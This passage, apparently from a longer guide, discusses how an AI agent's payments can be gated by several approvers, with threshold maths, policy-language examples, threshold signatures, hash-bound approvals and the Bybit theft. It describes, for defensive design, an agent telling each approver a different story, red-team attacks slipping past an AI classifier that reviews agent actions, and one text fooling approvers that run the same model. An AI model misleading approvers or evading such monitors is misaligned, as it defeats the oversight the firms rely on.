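If up to t of the n approvers may be corrupt, any two groups of k approvers must share at least t + 1 members to guarantee that they share an honest one, so 2k − n ≥ t + 1. If the rule must also work when the t corrupt approvers withhold approval, k can be at most n − t. Together these conditions require n ≥ 3t + 1, so three of four is the smallest rule that copes with one corrupt firm. A single gate that records the first sale could refuse the second even if the two groups of approvers had no members in common. The overlap condition matters most when several gates act separately or when software can't recognise the conflict.

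If each of n approvers independently approves a bad action with probability p, the chance that at least k do so is

P = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i approvers from n. For two of three and p = 5%, this gives 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.73%. The same formula gives the chance that enough approvers are available, with p as the chance that each one is. The table uses 5% for wrong approval, assuming that everyone answers, and 90% for availability:

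| Rule | Bad action gets through | Enough approvers available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 81% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 72.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 91.9% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 99.7% |

Going from one approver to two of three improves both error figures, as does going from two of three to three of five, but each action then requires asking more people and doing more reviews. The error figures also depend on approvers making mistakes independently, and an invoice forged well enough to fool one treasurer may well fool the others.

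A mandatory approver reduces availability. If the two approvals must include West's, the chance that a bad payment gets through falls from 0.73% to 0.49%, but the chance that the needed firms are available falls from 97.2% to 89.1%. That chance can no longer exceed 90%, because West itself is available only 90% of the time.

Repeated attempts weaken any of these rules. If the agent can propose the same bad payment ten times and the treasurers judge it afresh each time, the chance that two of three approve it at least once rises to about 7%. That is a reason to make a refusal final and to show approvers any earlier refusals of the same payment.

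### Thresholds in policy languages

Several policy languages have a construct for thresholds. In SPKI, a certificate system of the 1990s, the venture's rule would look like this, with k and n between hash signs and the firms' names standing for their keys:

```
(k-of-n #02# #03# North East West)
```

In *SPKI Certificate Theory*, Ellison (1999) explains that the verifier selects k of the n keys and follows a chain of certificates from each to the same final key, which could be the agent's. It then intersects the permissions and validity periods along the selected chains. If those certificates cover "payments up to €50,000", they create a joint delegation; to serve as approvals, they would have to name one exact payment. Ellison's example requires three of seven keys for ordinary permissions and five of seven for editing the access list, so that the keyholders can replace a lost key but three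 keyholders alone can't change the group's membership.

KeyNote puts the threshold in a field for the parties whose support an action needs, and the limits in a separate field:

```
Licensees: 2-of("north-key", "east-key", "west-key")
Conditions: (app_domain == "PAY") && (@euros <= 50000);
```

KeyNote evaluates the first line by replacing each key with the answer it supports and taking the kth-highest. If the only answers are yes and no, this is the same as counting approvals, but a policy can also have intermediate answers such as "approve and log". In an example from Blaze and colleagues, any two of six managers can approve spending below $1,000. For $5,500, two middle managers are not enough, and the request needs either the chief financial officer alone or the vice president together with one of five middle managers. KeyNote returns "approve and log" when the vice president and a middle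 manager approve it.

KeyNote and SPKI both need a list of keys. Delegation Logic accepts a list too, but it can also describe the eligible approvers by a role:

```
Venture delegates approve(payment17)
  to threshold(2, [North, East, West]).

Venture delegates approve(payment17)
  to threshold(2, ?X, Venture says isTreasurer(?X)).
```

The second rule, which Li and colleagues call a *dynamic threshold*, doesn't need to change when a treasurer leaves or joins. The system identifies treasurers by their credentials, so anyone who can issue a treasurer credential can create approvers.

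The language also allows weights, but to keep decisions fast to compute, the required total can't exceed the number of names. The owners' votes of 50, 49 and 1 would break this rule. Weights of 2, 1 and 1 with a required total of 3 satisfy it and have the same minimal sufficient sets.

XACML is an XML-based policy language that the standards body OASIS maintains, most recently in OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017). It has a function called n-of, shown here in shorthand:

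```
n-of(2, north_approved, east_approved, west_approved)
```

Sun's *Class NOfFunction* documents an implementation that takes an integer followed by true-or-false values. It returns true if at least that many of the values are true, evaluating them one at a time until it can determine the result. It can also return "indeterminate", which a gate must treat as a no. The function only counts true values and does not check whose approval each one represents, so the policy's author must make sure that each value represents a different firm.

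Rego, the language of the policy engine Open Policy Agent, has no special threshold construct but can count the members of a set:

```
eligible := {"north", "east", "west"}
approved := {a.firm | some a in input.approvals}
allow if count(approved & eligible) >= 2
```

The second line collects the names of the approving firms, assuming that the gate has already verified their signatures and that each approval is for this payment. Because a set contains each name only once, two approvals from North count as one. The "&" removes any firm that isn't eligible. If the rule used "== 2" instead of ">= 2", it would no longer be monotone, and West's approval would block a payment that North and East had already approved.

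Some logic-based policy languages count approvals in a similar way. *Declarative Reconfigurable Trust Management* (2009) describes a bank that accepts a customer's credit if at least three credit bureaus do. Its language counts the bureaus that agree, or can add up their weights if some are more reliable. *SAFE* (2015) leaves counting to an outer layer of its language because including it in the core logic would make decisions intractable.

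### Systems that cannot count

Some companies manage permissions with relationship-based systems modelled on Google's Zanzibar. These store facts such as "this person is an editor of this folder" and derive permissions from them. OpenFGA, an open-source system of this kind, is also marketed for agents. Its *AI Agent Authorization* recommends giving each agent its own identity and limited, revocable permissions.

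These systems check whether a user belongs to the set of users who have a certain relation to an object. *Overlaying Governance* describes how a policy can build that set from stored facts and other sets, by following links between objects and by taking unions, intersections and exclusions. Each of these operations produces another set of users. None returns the size of a set, which is what a rule such as "at least two firms have approved" tests. OpenFGA's conditions don't provide a count either, since they only determine whether a stored fact applies to a given request.

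One workaround is to write out every sufficient combination. When a firm approves, the system stores a fact that gives the agent that firm's permission for the payment, and the policy combines the permissions:

```
can_pay: (north_ok and east_ok) or (north_ok and west_ok)
         or (east_ok and west_ok)
```

Writing out a four-of-seven rule as combinations of firms takes 35 combinations, and a six-of-twelve rule takes 924. Intermediate definitions can shorten the policy. For example, at least four of seven firms have approved if the seventh has and at least three of the other six have, or if at least four of the other six have. Repeating this step replaces the 35 combinations with 16 short definitions. But the firms are still listed in the policy, so adding an eighth means rewriting it, and a reviewer will find the definitions harder to check than a single number.

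The other workaround is to let a trusted program outside the system count the approvals and store one fact, "payment 17 has its quorum". *Overlaying Governance* does this for joint delegations. The policy stays simple, but the counting program becomes as critical as the gate, since anyone who controls it can record a quorum that was never reached. The program must also remove the fact if a firm later withdraws its approval.

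Exclusion, however, makes it easy to add a veto by refusal. The policy can grant the permission to everyone in one set "but not" to those in another, and a refusal puts the agent in the second set. The resulting policy is not monotone, so losing a refusal can let the agent act despite the veto, as in any other gate.

### Enough key shares or enough people

*Threshold cryptography* also uses k-of-n rules, but applies them to secrets. In Shamir's secret sharing, a dealer hides a secret in a polynomial and gives each participant one point on it. For a two-of-three rule, the polynomial is a straight line. If the secret is 5 and the line is f(x) = 5 + 3x, the shares are the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two points determine the line and therefore its value at x = 0, which is the secret. With only one point, the line could still have any value at x = 0. Real systems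 do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret.

A *threshold signature* applies the idea to signing. Each participant holds a share of a signing key, and k of them together produce one signature without assembling the key. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) presents a design from the company EternaX Labs for holding digital assets. Porechna points out that a threshold signature serves to show both who approved and that enough parties did. The alternative is to collect a separate signature from each approver and count them. This gives a clear record of who signed, but a thief with k of the signing keys can authorise anything.

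Porechna's proposal requires both separate signatures and a jointly computed *seal*. During setup, the members create shares of two secret numbers, k₁ and k₂, which nobody knows in full. Each pair of secrets is used for only one operation. The members derive a number x from the operation's details, and each approver uses its own shares to compute a point on a polynomial, then signs this contribution with an ordinary key. Enough of these points yield the seal, k₁x + k₂. An attacker who steals enough signing keys to meet the threshold still can't produce the seal without the shares. This protection depends on storing the keys and shares separately, because an attacker who takes over that many machines holding both can produce the signatures and the seal. Porechna suggests extending the seal to weighted rules and to thresholds that rise with the value of a transaction, but the paper's security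 analysis covers only a fixed number of equally weighted approvals.

None of these techniques shows that a person looked at the action. Schrock writes that rebuilding a secret from its shares proves only that somebody combined enough shares, and forbids implementers to call this human authorisation under the draft. If each of the venture's firms kept its share on a server that automatically responded to the agent's requests, the bank would receive a valid two-of-three signature for a forged invoice that no treasurer had seen.

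The venture could still use both signed approvals and a split bank key. The approvals would record that two treasurers had agreed to the payment, and splitting the key among the firms would prevent an attacker from making a payment by breaking into just one server, even the one that runs the gate. But each firm's server would have to check the approvals itself before using its share of the key. If it relied on the gate to check them, an attacker who controlled the gate could still obtain a valid signature.

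## Tying each approval to one exact action

A gate can count approvals correctly and still pay on too few of them, if they concern different payments. Suppose North approves sending €40,000 to one account for the pumps, and East approves sending €40,000 to another. The gate holds two approvals, but each payment has only one. It therefore has to count separately for each proposed action a:

approvals(a) = { p : principal p has approved exactly a }

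and allow a only if this set is sufficient under the rule. To do so, the gate needs a reliable test of whether two records concern the same action.

### From a payment to a hash

The usual test compares *hashes*. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number. The same text always gives the same number, and nobody knows how to find two different texts that give the same number. Changing a single digit of the text gives an unrelated number.

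Programs can write the same payment in many ways, for example with the amount before or after the account, and each version has a different hash. Software therefore first puts the action into a *canonical form*, with fixed rules for order, spacing and notation. Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, a companion to the EP-QUORUM draft, uses a scheme that sorts the fields by name and removes optional spaces. The pump payment might look like this, with line breaks added and some fields left out:

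```
{"action_type":"payment.send","initiator":"venture-agent",
"parameters":{"account":"...4417","amount":"40000.00",
"currency":"EUR","invoice":"P-208"},
"policy_id":"two-of-three@v3","requested_at":"2026-12-01T09:00:00Z"}
```

Even after this treatment, "40000" and "40000.00" have different hashes unless the venture fixes the number of decimals, because the amount is stored as text. This mismatch would only delay a legitimate payment. Leaving out a field is worse, because the agent could then change it without changing the hash. If the record named the manufacturer but not the account, the agent could send the money to any account. In ChainIT's payment protocol, Blackburn and colleagues hash the payer, source, payee, destination, amount, currency, payment network, fees and validity period, among other fields.

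The firms may not want account numbers in a record that auditors and counterparties will see. Schrock lets the record contain a hash of the number combined with random text, as long as the system making the payment can recompute the hash. Without the random text, anyone could hash every possible account number until one matched.

### What each approver signs

A signature on the action's hash alone would show that a treasurer had approved the payment, but not under which rules or until when. Schrock has each approver sign an *authorization context*, which contains the action's hash and several other fields:

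| Field | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Hash of the action | Using the approval for a different payment |
| Hash of the policy | Using it after the rules have changed |
| Audience | Using it at a system it was not meant for |
| Random number shared by all approvers | Combining approvals from separate requests |
| Random number for this approver | Presenting the same approval again as a new one |
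| Expiry time | Using it after the deadline |

Each treasurer's context has its own name and random number, so North and East sign different texts that contain the same action hash. The policy hash matters when the rules change partway through approval. Suppose the agreement requires all three firms to approve, and North approves a doubtful payment because it relies on West to look closely. If the venture then changes the rule to require only two of the three, North's approval does not count under the new policy, even if the policy keeps its name.

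Before releasing the payment, the gate puts the request that will go to the bank into canonical form, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in every signed context. It can't rely on a hash from the agent, because the agent could attach the old hash to a new request. Schrock requires every implementation to pass a test in which someone uses an approval of one action to authorise another. He also prefers to put the check in the system that carries out the action, so that no later step can change the request.

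Suppose North and East have both approved the payment to account 4417. The agent then reads an email, apparently from the manufacturer, announcing a new bank account, and changes the number to 4471. The new payment has a new hash and no approvals, so the gate blocks it until two treasurers have reviewed the change. The earlier approvals cover the payment to the old account until they expire or the firms withdraw them. But if the email had arrived before the treasurers' first review, the payment they approved would have included the false account, and every hash would have matched.

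Blackburn and colleagues point out that the same problem exists without agents. Two employees can approve a batch of payments on screen, and the file their company later sends to the bank can differ from what they saw.

Schrock, whose company EMILIA Protocol is developing the format, maintains computer-checked formal models of the format's rules, including the rule that a signature counts only for the context it covers. The models deal with what approvers signed, but not what they saw when they signed it.

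### The Bybit theft

A treasurer can't tell from a hash which action it represents, so they read a description on a screen and click to approve, and a device signs the hash. If the description and the hash belong to different actions, all the checks above still pass.

Attackers used this gap on 21 February 2025 against Bybit, a Dubai-based cryptocurrency exchange. Bybit kept a large amount of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a wallet managed with software from a company called Safe. Each transaction needed three signatures, from a group of six possible signers according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). According to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, chief executive Ben Zhou was at home in Singapore that evening when he and two other executives had to approve what looked like a routine transfer between Bybit's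 own accounts. Half an hour after he approved it, the chief financial officer called to tell him that all the ether was gone.

The attackers had taken over the computer of a Safe developer and used it to alter the code of Safe's website. According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, the security firm Sygnia found that the altered code acted only on transactions from Bybit's wallet and one other address, so other customers would have noticed nothing. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what it did when a Bybit signer began to sign:

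1. It saved a copy of the transfer that the signer had reviewed.
2. It put a different transaction in its place.
3. It sent that transaction to the signer's device for signature.
4. It restored the original transfer but kept the signature for the replacement.

The signers therefore saw, on Safe's real website, a transfer to the correct address. The transaction they actually signed made the wallet run a piece of the attackers' code. The code's only function was named "transfer", but it moved no money. It replaced the stored address of the wallet's own program with the address of the attackers' program. The wallet then ran that program, which had functions for emptying it. The attackers took 401,347 ether and other tokens within 13 Ethereum blocks, or about two and a half minutes. Two minutes after the signed transaction went through, they put the clean code back on Safe's website.

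The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until October 2026, when hackers took an estimated $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance (Malinga, 2026, *Binance hit by $6.3bn crypto-currency hack*). Binance's early findings concern unauthorised withdrawal requests, possibly sent with access from an engineer's laptop, rather than signers misled by a screen.

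At Bybit, the wallet verified three valid signatures on exactly the transaction that it then ran. The three signatures added no protection because, as Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) notes, all the signers used the same compromised interface. A single altered file caused all three signers' mistakes. Requiring all six signatures would not have helped if the other three signers had relied on the same interface.

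The signers did have a second screen, on the hardware devices that held their keys. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Zhou, the last to sign, said he hadn't checked the transaction there. Checking might not have saved the money. Rivas and colleagues compared how the two transactions would look on such a device, and both are mostly long strings of hexadecimal digits. The most important difference was a field that read 1 instead of 0, which meant the wallet would run another contract's code as its own. Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of that type five weeks earlier.

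### Fixes proposed since

Safe's server now rejects a proposed transaction if the signature doesn't match it. Rivas and colleagues infer that during the attack the server accepted the restored transfer with a signature for something else. If the server had recomputed the hash then, it would have stopped the attack in the form it took. The check does not stop attackers who control a website from showing signers a false description and submitting a transaction that matches their signature.

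Another fix is to make the signing device's screen readable. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) describes a standard for this, launched in May 2026 by a group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation. Developers use a common format to describe what their transactions do, independent reviewers attest that the descriptions are accurate, and each wallet chooses which reviewers to trust. The descriptions accompany transactions but are not part of them, so the protection depends on what a wallet does when a description is missing. Bybit's attackers had created their contract only three days before the theft, and a trusted reviewer is unlikely to have vouched for it. A wallet that refused transactions without a trusted description would have blocked the theft, but one that showed the raw data instead would have left the signers unable to read what they were approving.

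CertiK recommends simulating a transaction before signing it, and checking it on a second device. The simulation has to run on a machine attackers don't control. In October 2024, attackers took about $50 million from Radiant Capital after compromising several developers' devices, and neither the signers' reviews nor their simulations revealed anything wrong.

Rivas and colleagues also propose two measures that don't depend on anyone reading carefully. Bybit needed its wallet only for transfers, so it could have used a simpler wallet with no instruction for running other code. It could also have had an internal service check each transaction against fixed policies. These are the stronger remedies, because a rule that the wallet may send ether only to Bybit's own accounts works regardless of what the signers' screens show. But the wallet itself must enforce the rule, because Safe's wallet accepted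 a correctly signed transaction from any sender, and the attackers submitted theirs directly.

For agents, Schrock requires the approver's software to build its description from the same record it hashes, never from separate text supplied by the agent. A gate can also demand evidence of this. The approver's software hashes the description it displayed and includes that *display hash* in what the approver signs. The gate then regenerates the description from the action, hashes it and compares the two hashes. It must also verify that the evidence came from signing software it already trusts, because an attacker's software could report the right hash. Schrock acknowledges that even a match doesn't prove that the text reached the screen or that the approver understood it.

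Each firm in the joint venture could reduce this risk by using its own approval software on its own devices. If all three treasurers open a web page run by one supplier, an attacker who controls the supplier can mislead all of them at once.

### Different descriptions for different approvers

Approvers can sign the same hash, see the correct amount and account, and still decide based on different information. Suppose the agent tells North that East's engineers have inspected the pumps, and tells East that North's engineers have, when neither firm has inspected them. Both treasurers approve the same payment, each relying on the other firm's supposed inspection. They would have discovered the error if each had seen what the agent had told the other.

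Schrock's format has an optional field for the agent's reason for requesting approval. The field contains one of six standard triggers, such as an irreversible action or an unusually large amount, and can include a statement of up to 280 characters. If one approver's context has this field, every approver's context must have it with identical content, so the agent can't give North and East different reasons in the signed record.

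The field holds only a claim, which may be false even if everyone is shown the same reason. The signatures also remain valid when the reasons differ, because Schrock wanted older software to be able to verify them. The gate must therefore have its own rule for refusing approvals in that case. The gate also has no access to what the agent sends the treasurers by email or chat. The venture could forbid the agent to discuss a pending payment outside the approval screen, or copy every such message to all three firms.

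### How much one approval can cover

So far each approval has covered one payment. Approvers can also sign a sequence of actions or a rule describing a whole class of them:

| The approval covers | What the approvers sign | What the gate must establish |
|---|---|---|
| One exact action | The hash of the payment | The request has the same hash |
| A bounded sequence | The hash of a plan with limits | This step is in the plan, its turn has come and the limits allow it |
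| A standing class | The hash of a rule | The payment satisfies the rule |

*Bounded Execution Programs for Consequential Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes an experimental format for sequences of actions. A *bounded execution program* is a signed graph in which each node is an action and the links show which actions must come first. It also limits how often each action may occur, how much the actions may draw from one or more budgets, and how long the program is valid. For the pumps, the program could contain a deposit of €12,000 and a final payment of €28,000, with a budget of €40,000. The gate allows the final payment only after confirmation that the deposit went through. If the bank's connection fails during the deposit, the gate counts the €12,000 as used and blocks the final payment until the outcome is known.

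A node can specify an exact action or a *profile*, which describes a kind of action. A verifier that the gate trusts has to confirm that a payment fits the profile, because the agent's own assurance doesn't count. To add a step, the agent needs a new version of the program. The program has only one authoriser's signature, with a hash that points to separate evidence of authorisation. In the joint venture, that evidence would have to include two firms' approvals, and the gate would have to verify them there.

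Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, describe the broadest kind of approval. Their *delegation envelope* is a set of actions that an institution has authorised in advance:

D = { a : σ(a) and ε(a) and π(a) and ι(a) }

The four conditions test whether the action is what the user asked for (σ), rests on admissible evidence (ε), follows a permitted procedure (π) and falls within the agent's institutional authority (ι). The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and escalates or does nothing outside it. In the paper's example, an agent may rebook an employee's trip if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. The paper is a conceptual proposal without experiments.

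Armesto and Kolb also allow a version in which the agent may act if the four conditions probably hold, with a higher probability required for more serious actions. This suits tasks that nobody can specify completely, but it suits joint authority poorly because the three firms would have to trust one estimate of that probability. A firm that disagreed afterwards could not check the estimate the way it can check a hash or a €5,000 limit.

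With exact approval, the gate only checks whether the hashes match, so a cleverly worded invoice can't change the result. A rule that approves a class of actions can be wrong in ways its authors didn't foresee, and the agent may find the gap before they do.

The objection to exact approval is that it produces so many requests that people stop reading them. Schrock concedes that a separate approval for every action can be impractical, and Armesto and Kolb argue that institutions have always delegated by approving rules. How serious the problem is depends on the number of requests. If the venture's 400 invoices arrive over 90 days and the three treasurers share the 800 approvals equally, each treasurer reviews about four per working day, which is manageable. With 40,000 invoices, each treasurer would have more than 400 approvals a day and little more than a minute per approval, even with no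 other work.

Approval fatigue is only part of the problem, because people may also fail to check carefully when they have few requests to approve. Bybit's executives were moving a very large sum, and Zhou still signed without checking the device because the transfer looked routine.

Exact approval can also hide the combined effect of several actions. Armesto and Kolb note that steps permissible one at a time can be forbidden in combination. Treasurers who review the two halves of a split invoice on different days may not connect them, but a program containing both payments would show the total.

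The venture would do best to combine all three: its standing mandate for routine payments, its exact approval for exceptional ones, and new programs for staged purchases. Even a small payment should count as exceptional if the account number has changed.

The venture also requires more approvals to change the mandate than to make a payment. In Bybit's wallet, the same three signatures were enough either to move ether or to replace the program that determined whose signatures the wallet required.

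## Whether the approvers are distinct, independent and attentive

Even when every approval covers the right payment, counting approvals stops bad payments only under three further conditions:

1. The approvers are different people, from different firms.
2. Their mistakes are independent, so one approver's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.
3. Each approver reviews the payment before approving it.

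If three approvers make errors independently and each lets through 5% of bad payments, a two-of-three rule lets through only about 0.73%. A gate can use signatures and records to partly check that the approvers are distinct. Their independence and attention depend on how people and models behave, and most of the evidence about that comes from other settings, such as hospitals and coding tools.

### Different names, keys, people and firms

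Two approvals can differ in one respect and still come from a single source:

| What differs | How one source can still be behind both approvals |
|---|---|
| Names | One device signs for two accounts |
| Keys | One person owns two devices |
| People | Both work for the same firm |
| Firms | Both firms have the same owner, or hire the same outside treasurer |

Schrock's EP-QUORUM draft always requires each approval to use a different key and, by default, a different approver identifier. The key check catches someone who has enrolled one device under two names. The setting for the identifier check is called "distinct_humans", but the check only compares identifiers, so a person who has enrolled twice with two devices passes both checks. Schrock acknowledges this and leaves the problem to whoever maintains the directory of approvers. The venture would have to verify each person's identity at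 enrolment and look for duplicates across all three firms, because East can't tell from its own list that its new treasurer already approves for West.

The draft's roster has no separate field for an approver's firm. If North's treasurer and North's finance director are both on it, they count as two approvers, so North alone can authorise a payment. The venture's gate should therefore look up each approver's firm and count firms rather than people.

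That lookup can go out of date. If North buys East, or if East and West hire the same company to run their treasuries, the gate still counts two firms. The signatures don't show such a change, so the venture agreement should require the firms to report it and should specify when two firms count as one.

### Why the initiator's approval doesn't count

Whoever proposes a payment has already decided in favour of it. If the initiator were one of the three approvers, every bad payment would start with one approval, and only one of the other two would have to approve it by mistake. If each has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, almost twice the error rate of a single approver who did not propose the payment.

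Schrock's gate rejects an approval from the recorded initiator. In the joint venture the recorded initiator is the agent, so a treasurer who told the agent to propose a payment could approve their own request. The gate should also record who asked for the payment. If North's treasurer asked for it, a colleague could review it for North, or East and West would both have to approve.

### Approval by an AI system

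An approver can also be software. Since August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has by default used an AI classifier to review its actions for individual and team subscribers, instead of asking the user each time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the classifier as safer than a typical user.

A firm can authorise software to approve payments for it, just as it can authorise an employee. The software's approval then binds the firm, but shows only that the payment passed the software's checks. Such an approval is closer to a standing rule than to a fresh decision, so it can't satisfy an agreement that requires human review. Schrock's draft rules out such approvals by requiring every signature to come from a device that has just verified its user, for example by fingerprint.

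If the venture accepts AI approvers, the record should identify them as such, and the agent must have no control over their instructions. The firms should also find out which model each of them uses. If all three use the same model with similar instructions, the approvals will carry three names and three keys from three organisations but rest on nearly the same judgement. If the three copies always agreed, requiring two of three approvals would give the same 5% error rate as requiring approval from one copy.

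An attacker would also need only one text that fools the model. The safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and the classifier still missed 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened it. These attacks were designed to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower, but each successful attack would work on every firm that relied on the same classifier.

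### Mistakes that approvers share

People make shared mistakes too, for example when one forged invoice or false approval screen deceives all three treasurers. Suppose each treasurer still lets through 5% of bad payments, but 2 percentage points of that are common to all three. For 2% of bad payments, everyone is fooled. For the remaining 98%, the treasurers err independently with probability q, where

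0.02 + 0.98q = 0.05, so q ≈ 3.06%

The chance that at least two of the three approve a bad payment is then

0.02 + 0.98 × (3q²(1 − q) + q³) ≈ 2.27%

This is about three times the independent figure, although each treasurer is as accurate as before. Adding approvers or requiring all three to agree would barely help. Three of five would still let through 2.03% and three of three 2.00%, because no threshold can stop the payments that fool everyone. Halving the shared part to 1 point while keeping each treasurer's total at 5% would reduce the two-of-three figure to 1.47%. The firms would therefore gain more from checking invoices against separate sources than from hiring two more approvers.

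For two reviewers, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the same idea with a correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. If the reviewers' error rates are p₁ and p₂, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In the treasurers' example, ρ is about 0.39 for any two of them. They both approve a bad payment about 2.1% of the time, compared with 0.25% if their errors were unrelated.

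### How often language models make the same mistakes

A correlation of 0.39 is realistic for language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. Over 1,000 items, the average correlation φ between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes from k models:

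k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth at most about 2.6 independent votes. The limit for human annotators on this dataset was 5.8.

The nine models' majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model's 71.8%. That comparison understates what approval rules can achieve, because they can require more than a majority. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong, whereas a single model got about 325 of the 1,000 wrong on average. Requiring unanimity therefore removed most of the errors, but it left 681 items undecided. If the nine models had been independent, almost none of the unanimous answers would have been wrong. People disagree on many of the items, so some of the models' "errors" are defensible readings, though Kohli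 found that differences in difficulty explained little of the panel's shortfall.

Models that fail also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

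Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but may have a larger proportion of them in common. When one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. An AI approver could overrate the payment agent's proposals for the same reason.

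Choosing models from different families did little to stop them from accepting the same false claims in a test by Gorbett and colleagues. The test had 15 open models judge fixed true-or-false claims, and used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

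Diversity may help the venture more than those results suggest. The probes made many errors, so much of the overlap would have occurred by chance. If the same correlations apply to two approvers with error rates of 5%, the formula implies that using different models would reduce the rate at which both err from about 2.0% to 1.5%. A second model that is less accurate than the first could easily cancel that gain.

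The firms can't estimate the risk of a whole group of approvers failing together from the correlations between pairs. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models and finds that, on open-ended questions in mathematics, coding and science, pairwise correlation understated how often all of them failed together by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. On multiple-choice questions, the models hardly ever all failed together. None of these experiments involved approving payments. Before relying on three AI approvers, the firms should test those same three on a set of known bad payments and count how often two or more approve the same one.

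They can also catch some errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "the invoice matches the delivery" and "the invoice does not match the delivery". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The method misses every case where the models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are also consistent.

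The figure is even higher for forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so this number probably overstates how similarly the models would misjudge an invoice, which is already either genuine or forged when they read it.

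### When two people share a task

People may also check less carefully because somebody else is checking, which psychologists call *social loafing*. In the two experiments of *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants worked alone or with a partner on several tasks at once, including watching an automated system for failures. Those who had a partner and expected to be assessed only as a team made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even the two partners' combined results were no better than one person's.

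Participants who expected feedback on their individual performance didn't loaf. Each found about as many failures as someone working alone, so the team had an advantage. For the joint venture, this suggests telling each treasurer how many bad payments they personally missed, not just how many got past the gate.

Loafing can also occur when the other checker is a machine. Gizmodo reports an experiment by Dietlind Cymek of the Technical University of Berlin and colleagues in which people inspecting circuit boards found fewer defects if they believed a competent robot had inspected the boards first. Cymek said in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* that the laboratory setting was the main limitation and that the effect needed testing with skilled workers in real workplaces. In the meantime, a firm that uses both an AI reviewer and a treasurer would be wise to hide the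 AI's verdict until the treasurer has decided.

Banks and governments also use a second approver to prevent corruption, a practice called the *four-eyes principle*. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) tested it on 192 people who played ten rounds of a bribery game. A client could send an official a bribe of up to 12 units, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted it could then do the client a favour that cost the official 4 units, gave the client 16 and cost the public 24. In some groups one official decided alone, while in others two had to agree. If the two still disagreed after a second vote and a minute of online chat, the honest choice applied.

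Lone officials completed the corrupt deal 25% of the time. Pairs did so 47% of the time when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they split it. Either official in a pair could stop the deal, so if each had decided independently at the lone officials' rate, pairs would have completed it only about 6% of the time. In the pairs' messages, arguments about profit displaced concern for the public.

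The venture's treasurers differ from these officials, who profited from the bad decision, could discuss it and dealt with the same client for all ten rounds. The stakes were also small, with average earnings of about €14. The experiment shows that a veto offers little protection when both approvers gain from not using it, but not that second approvers generally increase corruption. In another bribery game, *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the second person on the briber's side. Adding that person had no effect when people played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

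### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have decades of experience with second checks by people who have no reason to collude, and many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) reports a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. A reviewer who didn't know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observed doses with the patients' records to find errors.

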